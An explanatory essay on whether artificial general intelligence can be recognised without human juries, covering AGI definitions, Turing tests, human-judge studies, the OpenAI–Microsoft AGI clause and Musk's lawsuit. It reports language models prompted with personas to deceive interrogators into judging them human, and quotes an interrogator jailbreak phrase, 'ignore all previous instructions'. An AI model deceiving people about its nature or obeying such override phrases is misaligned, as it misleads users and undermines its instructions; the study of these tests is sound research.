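# Can an artificial general intelligence be recognised without human judges?

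## What would it mean to recognise a general intelligence without a jury?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad cognitive ability at about the human level or above. The researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised the term in 2002, according to Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* in jasmi.news. They wanted to distinguish their work from single-task programs such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Several large companies now say AGI is their aim, and lawyers and officials have written the term into contracts and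 policies.

There is no agreed way to tell whether an artificial general intelligence exists. Some people think its general intelligence would be evident from what it does and says, so nobody would need to rule on it. Others reply that people dispute every criterion for general intelligence, and that choosing a criterion, applying it and interpreting the result all require human judgement. "Jury" here means any people whose verdict decides the matter, whether lay interrogators, a panel of experts or a court.

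### Two definitions that pull apart

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A common informal definition is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from the informal definition in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, and conclude that current large language models already qualify.

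A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. One example is a system that answers any question expertly but does nothing until asked. Chen and colleagues compare today's models to the Oracle of Delphi in this respect and hold that intelligence does not require autonomy, so such a system could be an AGI in the informal sense. It would fail OpenAI's definition, which requires a high degree of autonomy. The reverse can happen with a group of specialised systems that together run warehouses, write software and keep accounts better than people do, though none of them can learn an unfamiliar card game or follow the plot of a novel. If they cover enough paid work, they satisfy OpenAI's wording but not the informal definition.

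OpenAI's definition also ties the answer to the economy. Which work counts as valuable depends on what people will pay for, and that changes, so a machine could in principle start or stop qualifying as a general intelligence while remaining the same machine. Chen and colleagues leave money out. In a University of California account of their article, Johnson describes profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of what it is.

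Both definitions combine breadth and level of ability, which can vary separately. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the examples of the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets both by requiring the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI has become less specific. When its chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, he kept the promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity but did not define the term.

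### Turing's interrogators

The mathematician Alan Turing met a similar difficulty with the word "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he argued that looking for the answer to "Can machines think?" in the ordinary use of words would mean taking something like a Gallup poll. He called this absurd and replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The interrogator's error rate with the man and the woman is therefore the baseline for scoring the machine, as the philosopher Jack Copeland stresses in his introduction to the paper. Turing's best-known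 figure comes from his forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

The interrogator in Turing's imitation game may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum (which the machine gets wrong after a thirty-second pause) and a chess problem with mate in one move. Copeland points out that Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Under this proposal, a machine that plays well thinks, but a machine that plays badly might also think, in a way unlike humans.

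Turing changed the test to use a jury two years later, in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The jury would judge repeatedly and would sometimes be dealing with a man, so jurors could not safely answer "machine" every time. To pass, a machine had to fool a considerable proportion of them. Turing suggested calling the successful machines "Grade A", which avoided the word "thinking". *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes the script's requirement that jurors "should not be expert about machines".

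Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds an explanation for Turing's preference for non-expert judges in a report Turing wrote in 1948. Turing held there that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If two people watch the same machine, the one who has worked out its rules will feel little temptation to call it intelligent. Turing therefore had reason to expect experts to explain the machine's performance away, even though they might seem harder to fool. Gonçalves adds that a jury of ordinary people would register a change in public opinion, which experts might be too close to the subject to notice.

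Turing asked these jurors only to say whether the hidden player is a person or a machine, and the organisers know the right answer. The jurors don't decide whether the machine thinks. Anyone who accepts the game as a criterion for thinking infers that the machine thinks from the jury's frequent mistakes, and Turing had accepted that inference in advance.

### "We'll know AGI when we see it"

Sun once asked a friend what AGI was. The friend answered, "We'll know AGI when we see it", and compared this to the court case about obscenity. In that case, *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote that he knew it when he saw it. The comparison supports the friend's answer less than it seems to, because Stewart was one of nine people with the power to decide the case and was explaining his vote.

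Sun concludes that we won't know AGI when we see it. Some company will declare that it got there first, people will argue online about whether it counts, and the world will look much as it did the day before. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 went roughly that way. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the press briefing, where the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might date its arrival to Astra. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

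People who say that we will know AGI when we see it usually mean three things at once:

- General intelligence is a fact about a machine, whatever anyone decides.
- People can know that fact from the machine's outputs, without a panel.
- An institution can act on that fact without appointing a panel.

A person can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

Whether something has general intelligence may be a fact independent of anyone's judgement, just as whether a bridge can bear a lorry doesn't depend on what the inspector signed. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities and some abilities work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, there is no general intelligence for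 a jury to recognise. Chen and colleagues set this kind of doubt aside and assume that humans have general intelligence. They concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think that clear cases don't need one, since a human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it. This is coherent, because some people are plainly bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. But it leaves cases in between, where someone would have to choose a threshold if one were needed.

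Suppose there is a fact about whether a machine has general intelligence. Chen and colleagues argue that we can infer it from behaviour, because we already infer other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside their heads. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds the same idea in Turing's broadcast. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that we trust a person's answers partly because we know that a human brain produced them. A large enough lookup table, a store of prepared answers, could give the same outputs without reasoning. Maudlin does not doubt that intelligence is real, but he wants evidence about how the machine works as well as what it outputs. His demand leaves open whether a panel or anyone interested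 should weigh that evidence.

Institutions have a different problem, because they need a test they can apply. Sun cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI by whether OpenAI's systems could reach $100 billion in profits. A rule like that would work even if Gopnik were right, though someone would have to forecast whether the systems could reach that figure. OpenAI's Charter is harder to apply. In it, the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The typical trigger it gives is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which no accountant can certify.

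Some institutions can act without deciding whether a system is AGI. Bauschard (2026) argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that schools should respond to Astra now, because a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it satisfies every philosopher's definition. Regulators have less freedom if a law mentions AGI, because a company can contest their finding and they cannot defend it with a private conviction, however well founded. No regulator had to make such a finding when Astra launched. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that review before release was voluntary in the United States and that Europe had no such check.

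### Where judgement enters a test

Human judgement can enter a test when people choose the criterion, set the tasks, score the answers or interpret the score. We can use these four points to compare a chess match, a five-minute conversation and a school essay as evidence of general intelligence.

Most of the argument about chess is over whether it is the right criterion for intelligence. Gonçalves recounts that Turing was at first content with chess as a testbed, but his critics dismissed it as rule-bound and proposed mastery of language as the mark of thinking. His conversational game was partly a concession to them. The school essay rests on a similar choice, that writing well at some age or grade is a fair sign of general ability. The results of these tests cannot settle whether the criteria were the right ones.

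Setting the tasks takes little judgement in chess, where every game starts from the same position and the organisers decide only things like the opponent, the clock and the number of games. A teacher who sets an essay title decides much more. In a conversation, the interrogator makes up the tasks, but the organisers can still influence them. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes how the committee behind the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, saw that no program of the time could pass Turing's test as he had stated it. To give the programs a chance, the committee limited each conversation to a single topic, told the judges to respond naturally and chose judges so as to avoid too much sophistication. Even a detailed criterion can leave the choice of tasks open. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed levels of AGI from "emerging" to "superhuman" without specifying which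 tasks a system should face or how many would make it general.

The three examples differ most in how they are scored. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, and a short program can confirm it. This is a mechanical check, a procedure that returns pass or fail by fixed rules with no human opinion at the moment of scoring. An essay mark is entirely an opinion. A marking scheme narrows the range, but two careful teachers can still disagree. The conversation falls between them because each juror gives an opinion, and a clerk with the list of who was who can then count the mistakes.

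Someone then has to decide what the score means. A win over Kasparov showed superhuman chess, but few people took it for general intelligence. Mitchell likewise warns that a machine may match a person's score on a school or professional examination and still be unable to do what that person can do. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) argues that Turing's game measures how human a machine seems, and that it gives a yes or no where a measure of intelligence should give a quantity. Chen and colleagues give the game some weight, but only as the lowest of three tiers of evidence. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In a 2025 experiment that Johnson mentions, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, and people still had to decide how much that proved.

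"Jury-free" can therefore mean that no human judgement enters at the scoring, or that none enters at any of the four points. Chess has always been jury-free in the first sense, but none of the three examples comes close to the second. Gonçalves proposes a modern version of Turing's test in which a machine acts as the interrogator and generates new questions as the test runs. People would then do none of the scoring and much less of the task-setting, but they would still build the interrogator and decide how much weight to give its verdict.

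People may always have to choose the criterion. If general intelligence is a real property, researchers might come to measure it as physicists came to measure temperature. The makers of early thermometers relied on people's sense of hot and cold to check their instruments, and people later used the instruments to correct that sense. If Gopnik is right, the criterion will remain a choice. Someone who expects to know AGI on sight could also reply more modestly that a machine might do so much, so well, that it met every criterion anyone seriously proposed. People would still be choosing among criteria, but the answer would no longer depend on which one they chose.

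## How reliable are human judges and expert panels?

The organisers of Turing's game know which witness is human, so they can count how often jurors get it wrong. Researchers have now done this over a very large number of games, and lay jurors perform badly. Nobody has a known correct answer for whether a system is an AGI, so an expert panel asked to certify one could not build up a similar record of accuracy. We therefore have to look at how panels are set up, above all who can call for a verdict and who gains from it.

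### Lay interrogators

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which its programmers presented as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They had taken their pass mark from Turing's 70 per cent forecast, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from his criterion. The character's age and foreign English also gave the judges a reason to forgive ignorant or evasive answers.

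Studies with larger samples followed once language models could hold a conversation. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online game in which each interrogator judged whether a single witness was a person or a program. Interrogators judged the best version of GPT-4 to be a person in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and only 66 per cent for real people. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot.

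A test with a single witness is easier for the machine to pass, because the interrogator can fall into calling every witness human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to Turing's three-party arrangement, where the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is human. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer follow-up. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator messaged both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human and gave a reason and a level of confidence. The analysis covers 1,023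 games.

Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and background such as recent news and the rules of the game. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona from five candidate prompts after a trial run. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human, so pure guessing would produce 50%.

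| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Over both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 per cent of its games, so interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than the real person they were talking to at the same time. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were not choosing at random, which would have given it a score of about 50 per cent. It scored 23 per cent overall, which still means that interrogators chose a sixty-year-old rule-based program over a human in almost a quarter of its games. Some explained that the witness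 was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

Critics could reasonably suspect that interrogators would identify the machines if they had more than five minutes. Jones and Bergen tested this with 205 new Prolific workers in 396 games, each of which had to last the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators again did no better than chance against either model with the persona. They judged GPT-5 to be the human 59 per cent of the time, which was only just significantly above chance. LLaMa and ELIZA both scored about ten points lower than they had with Prolific workers in the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, although these were different people, and the number of messages in a game did not predict accuracy. Tests lasting hours might give different results.

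### What the verdict measures

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, sums and chess. Jones and Bergen found that theirs made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were linguistic style (27 per cent) and the flow of the exchange (23 per cent), and some wrote that they could "just tell". The witness's lack of knowledge was among the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict. A machine that answers everything reveals that it is a machine, so a more able machine has to hide more of its ability to pass as human. Turing anticipated this when he had his imaginary machine pause for a long time and then get a sum wrong.

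The effect of the persona makes it hard to interpret the score as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 is the same model under either prompt, yet a description of a slangy introvert raised its score from 36 to 73 per cent. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although a test of general ability should rank it higher, because GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA mostly turns the user's words back into questions.

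Jones and Bergen argue against the conclusion that the models won by simple tricks. In a three-party game, they say, the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with, not merely avoid suspicion. That is impressive imitation, but the human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that people told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old might have done as well as the model.

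One suggestion is that interrogators compare each witness with their mental pictures of how people and AI behave. This would explain how a machine can seem more human than real humans, since it may fit the interrogator's picture of a person better than they do. Scores could also change because people's expectations change, even if the machine stays the same. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the Turing test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". That is worth measuring for anyone worried about fraud or fake companionship, but it is weak evidence about AGI. A brilliant system can fail because its ability gives it away, and a modest one can pass because it is pleasant to talk to.

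### Would better judges help?

When a judge can't tell two texts apart, there may be no difference to find, or the judge may be missing one. Ordinary Turing tests cannot separate these cases, but Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They then showed more than 3,800 people one human and one machine answer about the same story and asked which was which.

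A simple statistical model, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, could tell the human answer from the machine's in each pair with 98 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and about 93 per cent for GPT-5. People detected much less of the difference, and less still with GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues measured their sensitivity on a scale where zero means guessing. People scored 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5 when asked to pick the machine's answer, and 1.10 and 0.27 when asked to pick the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when the machine answers were its own.

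These were written answers, not live chats, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the three-party games. But it does give quantitative support to Turing's suspicion that a verdict depends on the observer as well as the thing observed, so "indistinguishable" has to mean indistinguishable to a particular judge. Still, a more accurate judge of this kind would not be much use for recognising AGI. GPT-5 did well because it associated heavy punctuation and redundancy with machines and typing errors with people, and a ruling on general intelligence should not rest on such features of writing style.

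The evidence on whether experience improves human judges is mixed. In their 2023 game, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were better at detecting AI. In the three-party games, neither knowledge nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at spotting GPT-5's answer but no better at spotting the human one. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that people correctly told a real group discussion from a generated one 61 per cent of the time, and that length had no significant effect. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying them for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) instead uses 557 pairs of conversations from their experiments to test language models as judges.

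### The case for letting people ask anything

Despite this record, the main reason to want human judges is that a person can make up the next question after hearing the last answer. Developers can tune a system to a published test, deliberately or not, but not to a question nobody has thought of yet. A judge can also press on a vague reply, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. Jones and Bergen make this case for the Turing test and offer some evidence that probing works. Their interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been more skilful players. Still, lay interrogators seem unreliable less because they can ask anything than because few of them use that freedom to find out about ability.

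In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which tries to keep the judge's freedom but direct it at something more relevant. Andrew Ng is a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a browser and Zoom. A judge designs an experience lasting several days and does not reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the subject trains for a call-centre job and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

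Testing a machine on several days of work fixes many of the problems with a short chat test. Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, had to fake typing errors to fool the judges. That trick would not help a machine resolve a customer's complaint. The longer test also shows whether a system can learn a job and keep doing it, which a five-minute chat can't. And it compares the machine with someone who is good at the job, rather than with whoever else signed up for the study.

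Other faults remain. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a week in a call centre tests few of those tasks. The proposal doesn't specify how many jobs a machine should face or who should choose them, so a friendly judge and a hostile one could set very different tests in good faith. Scoring is easy if the job is closing tickets, but whether a marketing plan is as good as a professional's is a matter of opinion. Ng also doesn't say whether the judge would know which subject was the machine. Turing put his players out of sight so that the judge wouldn't know, because a judge who knows can mark the machine up or down for being a machine.

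Trials that last several days would also be expensive, because each needs a paid professional. Jones and Bergen could run a thousand games because each took five minutes. Organisers of the longer trials would probably run only a few, and the result would depend on which jobs and professionals they happened to pick. I would expect wide error bars, as would most statisticians.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

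A wrong verdict in any of these tests does little harm. But from 2019 to 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement under which a verdict on AGI could have affected billions of dollars, and they changed their minds several times about who should give it.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording through OpenAI's announcements. In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology and OpenAI would regain control of it. According to The Decoder, the aim was to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. The licensing passage Willison quotes does not specify who would decide when "pre-AGI" had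 ended, and he remarks that such a contract needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. The two companies had opposing interests over when AGI was reached, but little reason to argue over the wording while it looked remote.

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and the companies added a clause on "Sufficient AGI" that did name a judge. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to its investors, according to The Decoder, which cites a report by The Information. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put that sum at about $100 billion, according to an earlier report quoted by Willison.

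OpenAI's board would have made the forecast this rule required, and OpenAI had the most to gain from a positive one. The size of the sum gave Microsoft some protection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Microsoft would therefore probably have disputed a claim that $100 billion was within reach.

The two chief executives' public views matched their companies' interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that AGI was in sight. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype and "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and proposed 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy as the real test. Both may have been sincere, but a standard that one company can attribute to the other's self-interest is a poor basis for a verdict that both have to accept.

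In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The new terms also reduced the consequences of a declaration, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A confirmed declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's programming interface through its Azure cloud service. It could also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

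The panel removed the worst feature of the earlier version, which let OpenAI's board make a final ruling in its own favour. Unlike a profit threshold, a panel can also ask for new demonstrations and reject a system that meets the wording through a loophole. On the announced terms, however, the panel would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. If OpenAI found it convenient to stay silent, Microsoft and the public had no stated way to ask the experts for their view.

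Outsiders also could not judge how good the panel would be. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the companies for disclosing neither its members nor its criteria, and for giving no clear definition of AGI for it to apply. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only that August. Without published criteria, two equally competent panels could have reached opposite verdicts, and nobody could have shown that either was wrong.

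The panel probably never had anything to verify. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but two months later they replaced the arrangement. Under the new terms, described in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read this as the end of the AGI clause.

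OpenAI and Microsoft no longer need anyone to decide whether a model is AGI. They had tried a board and then a panel, but their agreement now relies on fixed dates and a cap, so neither company gains or loses payments by calling a model AGI. Greg Brockman could therefore talk loosely about AGI at the Astra launch that September without contractual consequences. Both companies had excellent lawyers and full access to the systems, but I wouldn't read too much into their switch to dates, because they had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in it.

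### The request for a court ruling on GPT-4

In February 2024 Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who later started the rival company xAI, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, trying to have a court decide whether GPT-4 was an AGI. The complaint, as The Decoder quotes it, stated that "GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm" and that it therefore fell outside the exclusive licence Microsoft had held since September 2020. It described GPT-4 as better at reasoning than the average human, but The Decoder wrote that reasoning was GPT-4's weakness on other benchmarks. Musk dropped the case just before a scheduled hearing and gave no explanation, as ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* reports.

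Musk then filed a new suit in federal court in August 2024, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), with a broader request. He asked the court, if it found the licence valid at all, to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation models were AGI and that the licence did not cover them. The complaint records that the defendants denied this. OpenAI was therefore on the side saying that AGI had not arrived, although it stood to gain from AGI under its contract with Microsoft.

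A ruling would have revealed less about GPT-4 than the request implied. Courts often have to apply vague contract terms, and they do so largely by asking what the parties meant. The judge could have decided whether GPT-4 was "AGI" as OpenAI and Microsoft used the word in 2020, but that would have given a researcher with another definition no reason to change their mind.

The case never reached the request about AGI. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, put some claims on hold and sent others to an early trial. Her May 2025 order on that first phase, *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), does not include the request among the claims it covers. Two claims remained at the trial in spring 2026, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (NPR, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The technology was not on trial, as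 Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) put it, and the judge warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by the dangers of AI.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not rule on the merits. According to DW, the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. GPT-4 was three years old by then, and OpenAI had long since moved on to other models.

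## Is general intelligence evident from behaviour alone?

Nobody convenes a panel to decide whether a new colleague is intelligent. People talk to her, watch her work and form an opinion. In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that we should treat machines the same way, and that anyone who does so will find that general intelligence has already arrived. Theirs is the fullest recent case for doing without a jury, and it runs roughly like this:

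1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. We know this about a particular person from what she says and does, without looking inside her head. No single observation is decisive, but observations add up.
3. We should ask of a machine only what we ask of a person.
4. Current large language models converse, reason and solve problems across many fields, in some of them at expert level. We credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
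5. General intelligence explains this record better than any rival explanation does.
6. Current large language models therefore have general intelligence.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it when she diagnoses measles from a rash. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and a better explanation could overturn it.

Chen and colleagues' argument need not depend on behaviourism, the view that being intelligent just consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, though one commenter on Daily Nous thought it did. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, contrasts two pictures of intelligence. In the first, intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms to get out of school. In the second, it is like fluency in Italian. Someone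 who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking it, because there is nothing more to fluency than that. Behaviourism requires the second picture, but Chen and colleagues can accept the first, since doctors diagnose colds from symptoms. Their argument only requires that faking be a poor explanation of the behaviour.

### What a machine need not have

The argument depends heavily on step 3. According to Johnson's account of the article, Chen and colleagues name four things that general intelligence does not require. A machine need not be perfect, since few people know everything even about their own speciality. It need not master every kind of task, because no individual does. It can work quite differently from a human mind, because the brain is only one possible design. And it need not surpass people, since a machine that did would be a superintelligence.

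Chen and colleagues answer several familiar objections in a similar way. Language models confidently assert falsehoods, but people also have false memories and biases. The models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays no worse than one who took one. The models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever sent us radio messages.

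Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, yet call it a human-centred bias when critics point to human tasks that involve a body. Chen and colleagues' own definition is human-centred. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but it might not be *generally* intelligent by this standard. They could reply that moving about isn't a cognitive task, but then a human has to judge which tasks are cognitive before anyone looks at the outputs.

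Step 4 rests on the three levels of evidence from the first section. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. At the expert level, Chen and colleagues look for olympiad medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached both levels. They don't require the third level, revolutionary discovery, because hardly any human would reach it.

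*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford, had made a similar claim in 2023 about much weaker models, which still got simple sums wrong and invented court cases. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasised breadth. Older systems did one job, or a fixed set of jobs that their engineers had planned for. The new models could handle almost any topic, dozens of languages and several kinds of input, and could attempt a task nobody had foreseen after reading a description or a few examples. The two expected people to look back on these models as we look back on ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later ones outperform it. The comparison suits the models' breadth, but it does not show that they had reached the human level.

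### Ten results, or one result ten times

Since step 5 compares explanations, we can put numbers on it. Let one hypothesis be that a machine has general intelligence and the other that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

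Evidence from behaviour can accumulate even if no single test is decisive and no judges vote. A sceptic might start at odds of 1 to 9, a 10 per cent probability that a machine has general intelligence. The machine then does well on a test, and a good result is three times as probable from a generally intelligent system as from any other. This is weak evidence, and it raises the odds only to 1 to 3. If nine more results of the same strength follow, all independent of one another, the ten ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and dividing by 9 gives odds of 6,561 to 1.

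The arithmetic fails if the results aren't independent. For example, the questions for all ten tests, or close variants, might have been in the machine's training data, a problem known as contamination. If contamination explains the first success, it also explains the other nine, so the ten results count as about one and the odds stay at 1 to 3. The sceptic still thinks the machine probably lacks general intelligence.

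Even a small suspicion of contamination greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the sceptic allows a 1 per cent chance that, if the machine lacks general intelligence, leaked answers would carry it through all ten tests as reliably as real ability would. A machine without general intelligence would then pass all ten at least a hundredth as often as a machine with it, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100. The odds drop from 6,561 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and another ninety tests open to the same leak would leave them there. Raising them further requires results that a leak could not produce, such as correct answers to questions written after the training ended.

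Bayes' rule also helps us assess the analogy between machines and other people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin compares the problem to buying fruit. In a grocer's shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Language models put us in a similar position, because their makers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing to produce more text like it. We should therefore expect fluent, sensible text from them whether or not they have general intelligence, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. We also start from much better odds with a person, because we know she has a brain like ours.

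Maudlin is right that a system's origin is evidence, and taking it into account is not prejudice against machines. But the system's origin weakens the evidence from conversation more than the other evidence, because imitating human text explains small talk much better than it explains a correct solution to a problem that no human text solves.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block had already given the classic version of Maudlin's lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was attacking the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. To be fair to the idea, he removed human judges from it, since they can be gullible or biased against machines. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without relying on a judge, but he granted his opponents such a definition and argued that the idea fails anyway.

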